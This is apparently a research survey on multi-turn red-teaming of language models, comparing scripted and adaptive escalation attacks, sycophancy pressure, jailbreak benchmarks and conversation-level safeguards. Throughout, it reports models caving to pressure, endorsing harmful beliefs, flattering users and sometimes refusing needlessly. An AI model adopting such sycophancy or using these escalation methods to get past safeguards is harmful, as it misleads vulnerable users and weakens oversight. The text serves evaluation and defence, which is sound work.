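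Gradual escalation means moving from harmless messages towards an unwanted output in small steps. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan made it widely known with a 2024 paper on multi-turn attacks. The steps can follow a plan written beforehand, or the controller can decide after each reply whether to go on, wait or change direction. Both versions spread the request over many messages, so comparing them isolates the effect of feedback if nothing else differs.

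### Fifty simulated patients

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep to professional limits in long conversations with someone in distress. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles from a single template. Each profile contains a life situation, a psychological difficulty, a plan for 20 turns and a description of the replies that count as violations. GPT-5.2 then played the patients in conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3, which did not see the profiles.

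In the static arm, the patient followed the plan regardless of the target model's replies. The first six turns were everyday talk, pressure began at about turn 7, and it was strongest from turn 13. In the adaptive arm, a planner used each reply to choose how the patient should continue.

A judge checked every reply against the criteria in the profile. Violations included promising that nothing could go wrong, taking on the role of a therapist, encouraging the patient to rely only on the model, and confirming a harmful belief. The conversation ended at the first violation or after 20 turns. Any reply could count, and both arms stopped at the first violation, so the fixed plan did not suffer from having to run on past a success. The results were as follows:

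| Target model | Violations, static | Violations, adaptive | Mean turn of first violation, static | Mean turn of first violation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 88% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

### Sooner, but hardly more often

With 50 conversations per model in each arm, the overall rates correspond to 131 violations out of 150 in the static arm and 132 in the adaptive arm. If the conversations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points higher in the static arm to about 8 points higher in the adaptive arm. Feedback could therefore have a modest effect that this sample is too small to detect. The adaptive arm's rate was 10 points lower for DeepSeek-Chat and 10 points higher for Grok-3,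 but the difference for each model is small enough to be chance.

The difference in timing is much clearer. The first violation came 5.50 turns earlier for DeepSeek-Chat, 3.52 turns earlier for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 4.67 turns earlier for Grok-3. All three 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, and the closest to zero is Gemini-2.5-Flash's, at 1.72 to 5.33 turns.

The planner mostly reached violations in fewer messages than the fixed plan did. It is unclear whether it also produced violations in conversations where the fixed plan would have produced none.

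The fixed plan already produced a violation in all but 19 conversations, so even a perfect controller could have raised the rate by only 12.7 percentage points. All three adaptive rates are exactly 88%, possibly because a few profiles have criteria that are hard to meet with any model, but the paper doesn't report whether the same profiles produced no violation each time. Testing models that resist the fixed plan more often would better show whether feedback adds violations.

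### Measuring the time to first failure

The mean turns in the table include only conversations that had a violation, so they can make a more effective method look slower. Suppose a script produces a violation at turn 4 in five of ten conversations and none in the other five. An adaptive controller produces the same five violations at turn 4 and also produces one at turn 18 in each of the other five. Its mean turn of first violation is 11, compared with 4 for the script, although it did at least as well in every conversation.

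One remedy is to count a conversation without a violation as lasting the full 20 turns. In the example, the means become 12 for the script and 11 for the adaptive controller. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. For the mental-health results, the measure gives about 10.6 turns for the static arm and 6.5 for the adaptive arm. The gap shrinks from 4.6 turns to 4.1, so the conclusion about timing holds. For DeepSeek-Chat, which had fewer violations in the adaptive arm, the gap shrinks more, from 5.5 turns to about 3.8.

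This measure also shows how "sooner" and "more often" are related. Let S(t) be the share of conversations that still have no violation after t turns, and let T be the turn limit. Then

mean turn = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(T − 1)

because every conversation adds one for each turn that it begins without a violation. A gap of 4.1 turns between the arms is therefore the sum of the gaps between their S curves. Both curves start at 100%, so the gap comes from the values after turns 1 to 19, where the adaptive arm was ahead by an average of about 22 percentage points. After turn 20 it was ahead by only 0.7 points. If the study had stopped at some earlier turn, it would probably have reported that feedback made violations much more common. The feedback effect depends on T, and a conversation limit of 20 turns happens to fall where the two arms have met.

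Some studies draw the whole curve instead of reporting a mean. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, uses a method from medical statistics called the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of conversations that reach turn i without a failure, dᵢ is the number that fail at that turn, and the product runs over all turns up to t. Conversations still safe after ten turns count as censored, meaning that any failure lies beyond the limit. When all conversations have the same limit, the estimator gives the share still safe. It becomes useful when some end early for other reasons, such as a software error, because it still counts the turns they completed. A curve is also safer than assuming that an early failure rate holds in later turns, since *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that the risk of an inconsistent answer varies over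 a conversation.

### Was it feedback or pressure?

Cheng, Kang and colleagues also instructed the adaptive patients to press more aggressively and to reach a violation in fewer turns, so adaptation was not the only difference between the arms. The average first violation in the adaptive arm came before turn 7, when the fixed plan had not yet begun to apply pressure. Much of the difference in timing may therefore come from when the pressure began.

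A fixed script that escalated sooner could plausibly match the planner's speed. For a rough estimate, assume that all violations in the static arm came after the six opening turns, and that those turns had no influence on what followed. Without them, the mean first violation would come at turn 3.2, earlier than the adaptive arm's 4.64. The second assumption is doubtful, because in pilot runs the models tended to refuse when the patient opened with an extreme request.

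The study tested a slow pace only with a fixed plan, and a fast pace only with feedback. It didn't test a fast fixed plan, in which GPT-5.2 gets the same instruction to reach a violation quickly but has to write all 20 messages before the conversation begins. It also didn't test a patient who reads the replies but keeps to the slow timetable. If the fast fixed plan also led to violations at around turn 4 or 5, the gain would come from the pressure to move quickly. If violations took until turn 9, feedback would be the better explanation.

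The static arm may not be purely open-loop either. The profile fixes the topics and the rising pressure, but GPT-5.2 writes the patient's messages during the conversation. If the wording of a message responds to the last reply, the static arm already contains a little feedback, and the comparison underestimates what feedback adds.

The same model also played the patient, the planner and the judge. The planner and the judge were a single program, and the adaptive patient's next message depended partly on the judge's assessment of the last reply. A controller with that information can steer towards whatever this judge counts as a violation, as the readability loop could with its formula. Setting the criteria in advance limits this steering but doesn't prevent it, because the judge still has to classify "I'm here for you every night" as kindness or a promise of exclusive support. Cheng, Kang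 and colleagues reviewed conversations from 20 randomly chosen profiles by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with the judge.

The kinds of violation also differed between the two arms, even though the overall rates were similar. Promises of certainty made up 56.5% of violations in the static arm and 48.5% in the adaptive arm. For patients with delusions or paranoia, the planner raised the share of replies that endorsed harmful beliefs to 100%. For a given type of patient, the fixed plan usually produced a wider variety of violations, while the planner tended to produce one kind repeatedly. Because each conversation stopped at its first violation, the data don't show which other kinds it could have produced. Feedback may well have made some specific outputs more likely even though the overall rate stayed similar.

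### Replaying the adaptive messages

Another control would replay the patient's messages from an adaptive conversation, unchanged, in a fresh conversation. The replay keeps the content and pressure of the original, but nobody adapts the messages to the new replies. The experimenter has to replay all the adaptive conversations, since picking only the successful ones would favour messages that succeeded by chance. An adaptive conversation that ended at turn 4 supplies only four messages, so either the comparison has to stop there too or the original conversation has to continue after its first violation.

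*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmless version of this experiment. It tests whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements, for example by pointing out that a beginner's spreadsheet project has grown far beyond what one person could build in two months. A simulated user reacts to the model's replies, and a program checks the last reply against fixed criteria. On 200 matched cases, models passed 36.5% of the time with the reactive user, 35.0% with messages replayed from an earlier conversation (a difference of three cases), and 43.5% with fixed templates that stated the same information.

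The test was seven points harder with the simulated user, who reacts to replies, than with the templates. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference not to these reactions but to the simulated user sometimes leaving out or rewording details that the templates stated plainly. As in the mental-health study, the scripted arm differed in content as well as in feedback. When the replay keeps the content the same, the difference almost disappears.

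When a model was replayed the messages from its own earlier conversation, the verdict changed in only 3.6% of cases. Chen and colleagues also took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and gave each model the messages written for the other. The model that had failed then passed 45.8% of the time, and the model that had passed then failed 54.2% of the time. Messages chosen in response to one model are therefore partly fitted to that model.

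Replaying an escalating conversation to the same model may succeed almost as often as the original did, in line with the replay result for deterministic models. Replaying it to a different model shows how much of the success came from fitting the messages to the first one. Neither replay can replace testing a script whose author has never seen a reply.

### Scripted and live users in tests of sycophancy

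Tests of sycophancy come closer to a clean comparison. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) ask a model a question that rests on a false belief or a stereotype, or assign it a side in a debate, and then apply pressure over five turns. The user's messages follow set strategies. In the debate setting, as *FIGS* (2026) describes it, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement in every round, so the wording does not depend on the model's replies.

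Tang and colleagues replaced the scripts with a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 5, that keeps a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns. The user reads each reply before choosing its next objection. A model fails when it states the false belief as generally true in its own words. Unlike the planner in the mental-health study, this user doesn't see the judge's scores. Claude Sonnet 5 is also the judge, but a human annotator who labelled 100 replies without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 88% of them.

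To find out what made the pressure effective, Tang and colleagues ran four versions of the user against DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the same 100 questions with false premises:

| Simulated user | Failures by turn 5 | Failures by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 20% | not run |
| Live user limited to four strategies | 33% | 81% |
| Live user played by a weaker model, all strategies | 46% | 75% |
| Live user, all strategies | 50% | 92% |

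The first and last rows differ by 30 points at turn 5, but the user in the last row also has a wider choice of arguments. The second row uses the same four strategies as the scripts, and the difference there is 13 points. This is the best available estimate of how much responding to the replies adds in this setting. With 100 questions per version, a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 25 points. Part of the 13 points may also come from wording, since a strong model writes the live user's messages, while the scripts are ready-made.

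The scripts end at turn 5, so we can't tell whether they would have caught up later, as the fixed plan did in the mental-health study. Gaps between controllers can widen or narrow over time. The weaker model trailed the full version by 4 points at turn 5 and by 17 at turn 25, while the user with four strategies trailed by 17 points at first and by 11 at the end.

Failures also continued to appear late in the conversations. On the same questions, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed 25% of the time by turn 5, 58% by turn 20 and 65% by turn 25. A 20-turn limit, like the one in the mental-health study, can therefore miss a meaningful number of failures. With a resistant model, the results after that limit could favour either arm.

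The live user's effectiveness doesn't seem to depend on chance in the target model's replies. When Tang and colleagues set DeepSeek V4 Pro to temperature zero, it failed in 51% of conversations by turn 5 and 91% by turn 25, almost the same as at the usual setting. If the model was close to deterministic in those runs, the replay result applies, and the live user's advantage came from finding the right messages for each question.

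### Long conversations without a matching script

Other studies of long conversations show larger effects, but they have no scripted arm for comparison or change the number of turns along with the feedback. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one model tries to change the stated beliefs of another, Llama 3.1 8B. The most persuasive model, DeepSeek-R1, had an average gain of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points in three. The paper attributes the larger gain to the ability to adapt, but three prepared messages might also have been more persuasive than a single message.

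The *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tests whether models keep to an operator's custom rules. GPT-4o broke a rule in 0.2% of single-turn tests, 0.1% of simple conversations and 25.1% of conversations led by an adaptive planner. For Qwen3-8B the rates were 1.8%, 1.7% and 84.4%. Both models' rates rose only when the planner led the conversation. But the planner's conversations were designed to provoke violations, and a rule counted as broken if any of five strategies succeeded. The 25.1% therefore reflects hostile intent and repeated attempts as well as feedback, and the results don't show how much of the increase would remain if both methods had the same number of attempts.

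Pressure in a fixed order can be highly effective without any planner. In *MedPRESS* (2026), simulated patients follow a set series of stages to press a model to agree with unsafe medical ideas. Unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% at the first question to 58.5% after one message of pressure and 75.7% by the last. Researchers who found similar figures with an adaptive patient, but didn't test a scripted one, could easily credit feedback for an effect that a script would also produce.

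Models may drift even when the user isn't pushing them to. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models moved away from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), GPT-5 played users who talked with Qwen 3 32B, with 100 conversations on each subject. Qwen's internal state stayed close to its usual assistant role in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about philosophy and in those where the user was working through emotional problems. The mental-health study would therefore benefit from a third arm in which patients talk about their troubles for 20 turns without seeking a violation. Any violations in that arm would come from the subject and length of the conversation.

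Nearly all of these experiments simulate the user with a program, and people may behave differently in a feedback loop. *PRISM-X* (2026), with 505 participants, compared real and simulated users in conversations with at least three user messages. More flattery from either a real user or the model predicted more from the other at the next turn, whereas the model became less flattering after a simulated user became more so. How quickly a simulated patient brings a model to its first violation may therefore be a poor guide to what happens with a real patient.

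## How much does adaptive red-teaming gain once the number of tries is equal?

Recent studies don't show whether an adaptive conversation beats an equal number of well-written single prompts. Most give the conversation more messages, more restarts or a more lenient judge. In the cleanest test with equal tries, feedback added almost nothing when testers had good records of what had worked before, and a great deal when they had none. But that test passed feedback from one request to the next, not between turns of a conversation.

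Adaptive red-teaming may have high success rates because the controller fits each message to what the target model has just written, as the planner in the mental-health study was designed to do. It may also succeed mainly because a conversation of ten messages gives it ten chances, and any method with ten chances would do well. If the number of tries explains all of the success, a conversation should succeed about as often as the same number of single prompts in fresh conversations, and the resampling formula should predict the result. These explanations may both be partly true. Testers need a controller that reads the replies if the replies matter, but if only the number of tries matters, they can send single prompts in parallel, which is simpler and faster.

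### What else differs between the arms

An adaptive arm usually sends more messages than a single-prompt arm, and a controller that may restart also gets more conversations. *TRACE* (2026) lists the budgets of several published methods. Two make three separate attempts at each request, with at most 7 or 10 turns per attempt, so one request can take up to 21 or 30 messages. Another makes up to six attempts in sequence and stops at the first success. Comparing any of these methods with one try of a single prompt is unfair.

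Long conversations also give a lenient judge more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successful attacks. Over ten harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is about 40% if the errors are independent. Counting success at any turn therefore inflates the success rate for conversations even if the target model behaves equally well in both arms.

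The conversations and single prompts being compared may also come from different writers. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts when each had one try. But a separate program wrote the single prompts, so the difference may come from the writers rather than the format.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on attack success rates, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which method is stronger, or which system is safer, rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier statistical work that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

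### Conversations that start where a prompt failed

A finance benchmark shows how the order of the tests can produce an apparent gain. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) sent 989 requests about financial misconduct to nine models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each request was first sent as a single prompt. Another model started an adaptive conversation only if that prompt failed, and the conversation ended at the first success or after five turns. The average success rate across the nine models was 80.0% for single prompts and 96.3% by the fifth round.

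This figure can't fall, because every request that succeeded in an earlier round stays in the count. It would probably rise even if conversations had no advantage over single prompts, because each round gives the failed requests another try. The benchmark doesn't include a comparison where the failed requests get more single prompts instead of a conversation.

A rough substitute is to compare the reported rates with those the resampling formula gives from each model's single-prompt rate. The table shows this comparison for the two models with the lowest starting rates, which had the most room to improve.

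| Round | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, reported | Formula | Qwen3-30B-A3B, reported | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 53.3% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 78.2% | 65.0% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 95.2% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 95.9% | 97.8% | 80.1% | 98.9% |

Nemotron's results follow the formula closely, as the strong form of the second reading predicts, but Qwen's fall far below it. Neither result is conclusive, because the formula gives only an upper limit for single prompts, which might have done much worse in practice. The models also ran at temperature zero in these rounds, so a fair control would send several newly worded single prompts for each failed request instead of repeating the same one.

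The three judges that scored the replies also gave the attacking model feedback after each turn, so the same measure guided the process and determined its success, as in the readability loop. Part of the rise may therefore come from messages that suit these particular judges.

### Budgets and judges change the ranking

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much such conditions matter. They ran five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests and four target models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. Each method ran first with the budget from its original paper, up to 50 interactions per request, and then with a common limit of ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. To check the scoring, they also recounted the successes, keeping only those that three different judges all accepted.

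Methods A and B below write each message during the conversation, while C, D and E plan their messages in advance. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over the four target models.

| Method | Original budget, own judge | Common budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Common budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (live) | 57.9 | 58.8 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| B (live) | 77.8 | 54.5 | 62.3 | 45.8 |
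| C (planned) | 88.7 | 68.4 | 38.9 | 32.7 |
| D (planned) | 85.9 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| E (planned) | 53.0 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 16.7 |

Under the original conditions, C and D are far ahead and A is fourth. When all methods have the same budget and the judges must agree, A is first and D is fourth. The budget hardly affects D, but it loses 66 points when the other two judges must agree. E loses 29 points from the smaller budget and 19 from the stricter scoring.

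B loses 23 points when its budget shrinks, so much of its original success came from additional search. A does as well with ten interactions as with its original budget, so tries beyond ten don't explain its success. However, A still gets up to ten tries, and the benchmark doesn't test ten single prompts for comparison.

Requiring all three judges to agree may be somewhat unfair to C and D. A method that stops when its own lenient judge accepts a reply has no chance to find one that the stricter judges would also accept. Zhang, Wei and colleagues rescored finished conversations, so some of the lost successes may reflect early stopping rather than a weak method. Running every method with the same judge in its loop would show how many do.

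### Does writing messages live isolate feedback?

The two live methods rank first and second, but this is weak evidence that feedback is the reason. With five methods, the two live ones would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. The methods also differ in many ways besides when they write their messages.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues started from method A and swapped in parts from other methods, one at a time. They replaced the part that writes messages, the part that repairs a failed message, and the part that decides whether to continue, retry or restart. The choice of message writer accounted for most of the variation in success, while the other two parts made moderate differences. They suggest that live writers may do better because these writers make better use of the replies.

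The experiment can't confirm this, because it swapped the entire message writer. The live and planning writers have different instructions and different approaches to developing a conversation, and either difference could explain the gap. All the planned methods also react to replies in some way, for example by rewriting a message after a refusal, so the experiment compares more feedback with less, rather than closed-loop with open-loop control.

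*MT-JailBench* allows a better test, because its message writer has a setting for whether to plan the messages in advance or write them live. Running the same writer in both modes, with repair and retries switched off, would come close to measuring the effect of feedback. If the planned messages did almost as well, method A's advantage would come from how it writes messages rather than from how it responds to the model's replies.

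A second kind of test could show what the early turns are for. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) keeps the later messages of a successful conversation unchanged and measures how much of the earlier history can be removed. If a conversation still succeeds without its early turns, the target model didn't need them in its context. They may still have helped the controller, which read the replies before writing the later messages.

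The benchmark also provides some evidence that more tries help. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues repeated complete runs with the message writers of A and B, success rose with the number of runs for both. Repeated random runs of one fixed plan eventually did about as well as a pool of different plans.

### Test writers trained on the target's replies

Feedback can also shape the controller before the conversation starts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared ways of writing tests by their success rate and by the number of queries, meaning distinct inputs to the target model. They divide the methods into three families:

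- Methods with prior knowledge only write tests without any contact with the target model. Existing benchmarks belong here, as does a model that simply receives instructions to write a test.
- Methods with offline interaction learn from the target model's replies to messages that came from elsewhere. In the experiment, a test writer learned from 140,000 recorded user conversations for each target model.
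- Methods with online interaction send their own messages to the target model, and training adjusts the test writer according to the replies.

The experiment covered three tasks. In the sycophancy task (73 test cases), the target model has given a correct answer and fails if it takes the answer back under pressure. In the preference task (20 cases), a user has stated a preference, such as a dislike of brown furniture, and the model fails if it later ignores that preference. In the harmful-string task (574 cases), the model fails if it produces harmful content that matches a given string of text.

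The trained test writer was Qwen3-4B, a small model, in two variants. One wrote a single new turn, and the other wrote two, with the target model's reply in between. Training used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring messages more likely. The main results cover five newer target models. The table gives success rates in per cent for the two online variants and, for preferences, the existing static tests as well.

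| Target model | Sycophancy, one turn | Sycophancy, two turns | Preferences, static tests | Preferences, one turn | Preferences, two turns | Harmful strings, one turn | Harmful strings, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 58.0 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 22.2 | 59.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.6 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 74.3 | 33.2 |
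| Qwen3 14B | 35.2 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 96.0 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.3 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 89.1 | 28.3 |
| Average | 41.8 | 38.7 | 25.0 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 76.8 | 35.0 |

Huang and colleagues report average online success rates of 45%, 19% and 77%. They averaged the better variant's result for each target model, so the figures for sycophancy and harmful strings are slightly higher than either variant achieved alone.

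On sycophancy, the static tests succeeded 20.6% of the time against Mistral but had almost stopped finding failures in the other four models, where they succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. The offline method averaged about 10% on sycophancy and about 14% on harmful strings, where an untrained Qwen3-4B with the same instructions succeeded about 4% of the time. Online training did far better on both tasks.

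Preferences are the exception, with static tests beating both online variants on the three smallest target models. Static tests averaged 25%, compared with 19% for the two-turn variant, and the offline method found no failures. With 20 test cases, each static success changes the rate by five percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 40% runs from about 22% to 61%. The static tests' lead on any one model is therefore uncertain, but the results give no reason to think that adaptive tests can replace static ones on every task.

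### When a second turn helps

The effect of the second turn depended on the task. Two turns beat one on all five models for preferences, perhaps because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to forget what the user said. On sycophancy, two turns won on three models and lost on two, and for Llama the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. On harmful strings, two turns tied with one on Mistral and lost by 41 to 66 points on the other four models.

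Only the harmful-strings task strictly compares a single prompt with a conversation. In the other two tasks, the test writer adds one or two turns to an existing conversation. On the harmful-strings task, single prompts succeeded more than twice as often as conversations on average.

On sycophancy with Mistral, Huang and colleagues trained variants with one, two and three turns for the same number of passes through the data, and success fell with each added turn. The loss must come from how well the training worked, not because conversations reach fewer outputs, since the best policy could still stop after one message. Huang and colleagues suggest that more turns make it harder to tell which message led to a success. They also suspect that the test writer starts with a bias towards direct requests, which work at once or not at all.

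### Feedback in training and feedback in conversation

Huang and colleagues call a method "online" if it trains the message writer using the results of that writer's own messages. A controller that reads the earlier replies in a conversation before writing its next message still counts as "offline", because the reply to that next message isn't used to improve it. The high success rates of online methods therefore provide little evidence about adaptive conversation.

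The untrained test writer and the trained one-turn writer were the same Qwen3-4B model, with the same instructions and the same access to the existing conversation. On sycophancy, the untrained writer succeeded about 2% of the time and the trained writer 42%, so the 40-point difference comes from feedback during training.

The trained writers also settled on a single pattern for each target model, the one that succeeded most often. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the one-turn writer for sycophancy produced messages that didn't refer to the subject of the conversation, so a tester could send the same message every time without reading anything. Against Mistral and Qwen3 8B, the pattern included details from the question or the earlier answer, so the writer still had to read those. In general, though, feedback in training had produced something close to a script, as with the combination lock, where feedback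 speeds up the search for an input that then works without it.

The replay result supports the same conclusion, because Huang and colleagues ran the target models at temperature zero. Feedback within the conversation could help one writer handle many questions, but it couldn't raise the highest achievable success rate on any one question.

When Huang and colleagues trained the writer on only one of the 73 sycophancy cases, it still succeeded about 30% of the time across the whole set, though this varied a lot with the choice of case. In the main experiment, they trained and tested on the same 73 cases, so the writer could have just learned answers to individual questions. The single-case result suggests that it also found a more general weakness.

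The number of tries was far from equal. The static tests used one try per case, whereas Huang and colleagues report that the online methods needed "a few thousand" queries. On sycophancy, the one-turn writer made at most 7,008 queries, or 96 per case (73 cases, three passes, and 32 candidate messages per case in each pass). The corresponding maximum total is 1,920 for preferences and would be about 18,000 for harmful strings. The offline method used a training set ten to a hundred times larger than the online methods needed, although testers could spread that effort over many different tasks.

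An untrained writer with 96 tries per case might also have found many failures. If its success rate on sycophancy were the same for every case, the resampling formula would give it at least one success in about 82% of cases. But its 1.4% rate on three of the models is one case out of 73, and if the same case succeeds every time, more tries would find no new failures. The true figure could lie anywhere between these extremes, and a fair count would also include the failures the trained writer found during training. Training still has one clear advantage because the finished writer needs only one try for each new test.

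Here too, the success rate depended on the judge. Huang and colleagues also scored the harmful-string task by whether the target string appeared anywhere in the reply. By that measure, single prompts succeeded 90.9% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B instead of 59.5%. Some of the extra successes were replies that quoted the string to condemn it.

### A control that replays fixed tests

An adaptive system can also learn from one test to the next without any training. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which one model writes a test, the target model answers and a third model judges the answer. The program uses the results to choose which kind of risk to test next and what to show the model that writes the next test. For text-only models, each test is a single message, so the program adapts only from one fresh conversation to the next.

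*CART* includes a static control that sends prompts from the same collection, word for word, to the same target models, and the same judge scores the replies. The adaptive program found failures at a higher rate than the control in every target model that had one. On a set of standard safety benchmarks, for example, the gap for GLM-5.2 was about 15 percentage points. In tests of models that use tools, the control found almost no failures.

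The two arms differed in several ways at once. Unlike the control, the adaptive program rewrote the prompts, chose which risks to test and kept a record of earlier results. Choosing which risks to test can raise the failure rate by itself. If a model fails 10% of tests of one kind and 50% of another, splitting the tests evenly gives a 30% failure rate, while running four fifths of them in the weaker area gives 42%, even if the tests are no better. Zhang, Lv and colleagues say that their rates describe what the program found and don't estimate how often failures occur in use.

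The two arms also partly counted different failures. The benchmark prompts mostly ask for something harmful. In the adaptive tests developed from them, failure rates were high for needless refusals, invented facts and false claims about the model's own identity, while plain compliance with harmful requests was among the rarest failures.

In a further experiment, the choice of writer affected the failure rate much more than the choice of judge. Seven models served as writer and judge in every combination, with Kimi K2.6 as the target, for a total of 49 adaptive runs. The average failure rate ranged from 12.7% to 57.8% across writers, but only from 17.3% to 28.5% across judges. The writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the judge for 5.6%. This agrees with *MT-JailBench*, which found that message writing matters most.

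The lowest rate among the 49 adaptive runs, 8.1%, was above the highest rate for the static control, 5.5%. But every adaptive run had both a capable writer and feedback. Separating their effects would require a control in which the same writer rewrites the same prompts once, without seeing any results. The size of the differences between writers suggests that this control could close much of the gap.

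### Five tries with and without feedback

One experiment does hold the number of tries, the available tests and the scoring constant. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a fixed library of 30 test methods from earlier papers and allows five tries per request, stopping at the first success. It varies only the order in which the program tries the methods.

The static version ranks the methods by their past success rates on a separate set of requests. The feedback version starts with the same rates and updates them after each request. It uses Thompson sampling, which represents what is known about each method's success rate as a probability distribution:

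Beta(5p + 1 + s, 5(1 − p) + 1 + f)

Here p is the past success rate, and s and f are the successes and failures so far on the current target model. Before each request, the program draws a random value from each method's distribution and tries the methods from highest value to lowest. A method with a past rate of 60% starts with an average of 4/7, or 57%. After three failures and no successes, the average falls to 40%, so other methods are more likely to come first.

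The table shows the share of requests with at least one success in five tries. For the GPT-5.2 rows with a safeguard, the experimenters added a separate protective program to the model.

| Target model and conditions | Static order | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with intent reconstruction | 62.0% | 62.2% |
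| GPT-5.2 with a consistency check | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with a harmful-content detector | 19.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no past success rates | 19.0% | 64.0% |

When the past success rates suited the target model, feedback made almost no difference or did slight harm. The harm came from probing, in which the program sometimes tries a less promising method first, and this lowered first-try success on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 92.0% to 86.2%. On GPT-5.2, where the old ranking was less accurate, feedback raised first-try success from 36.0% to 43.2%, but the static order had caught up by the fifth try. In the mental-health study, feedback also brought earlier successes but nearly the same total.

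Feedback helped more when the past rates were out of date. The detector changed which methods worked so much that the top method in the old ranking dropped out of the top ten. Even there, the gain was 6.4 points, and results with feedback varied by about as much (7 points) across five random orders of the requests. The 45-point gain in the last row is much larger, but the static version there has no past rates and tries the methods in random order.

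Other information can replace much of this feedback. In a third version, a language model used descriptions of the methods and the target model to rank the methods for each request. Without past rates or feedback, it reached 55% on GPT-5.2, compared with 64% for feedback alone. When it was given past rates and the detector was in place, it reached 28.0%, slightly more than Thompson sampling. Adding feedback raised this to 34.6%.

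The experiment isolates the value of learning from earlier requests. The program fixes the order of all five tries at a request before the first one begins, so the experiment doesn't test whether a controller should change its plan after the first try fails.

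## Can feedback on the model's side keep a conversation within limits?

Safeguards that follow a whole conversation can prevent many unwanted replies, but their guarantees don't cover a user who can write anything. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) built a small filter that cut the success rate of one multi-turn test method against GPT-4o from 60% to 3.5%. At the same setting, the filter also blocked more than a quarter of the general-knowledge questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. In other researchers' tests, it did little against several multi-turn methods.

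### A second controller

A developer can add a safeguard that reads the conversation with the target model and blocks a message, changes a reply or adds an instruction. The conversation then has two controllers, the user and the safeguard, and what the user can get the model to do depends on both.

To the user, the model and its safeguard behave as one system. If the safeguard follows rule σ, the best success rates become V1(σ), VS(σ, T) and VA(σ, T), in the same order as before. The developer wants a σ that makes VA(σ, T) small for unwanted replies while ordinary requests still get useful answers. Without the second requirement, the developer could prevent every unwanted reply by blocking every message.

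Like the help desk's filter, a safeguard that checks messages only one at a time can create a turn effect, because it may lower V1 without changing VS(T).

### One message or the whole conversation

Suppose an online shop allows its assistant to take up to £50 off an order. A customer asks for £20 off, then another £10, then another £25. A safeguard that scores each message alone allows all three requests because each is under £50, so the customer gets £55 off. If the safeguard keeps a running total instead, it stops the third request because that would bring the total to £55.

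The risk of a conversation may not equal the sum of its messages' risk scores. If a harmless chemistry question scores 0.1 and the limit is 1, a student would exceed the limit with the eleventh question. The safeguard could reduce the old total by a fifth before adding each new score, which would keep the student's total below 0.5, but early messages would then count for less. Two messages can also be harmless separately and harmful together, and no sum of separate scores will show this. A safeguard therefore needs to score the whole transcript, or a summary that keeps the relevant details.

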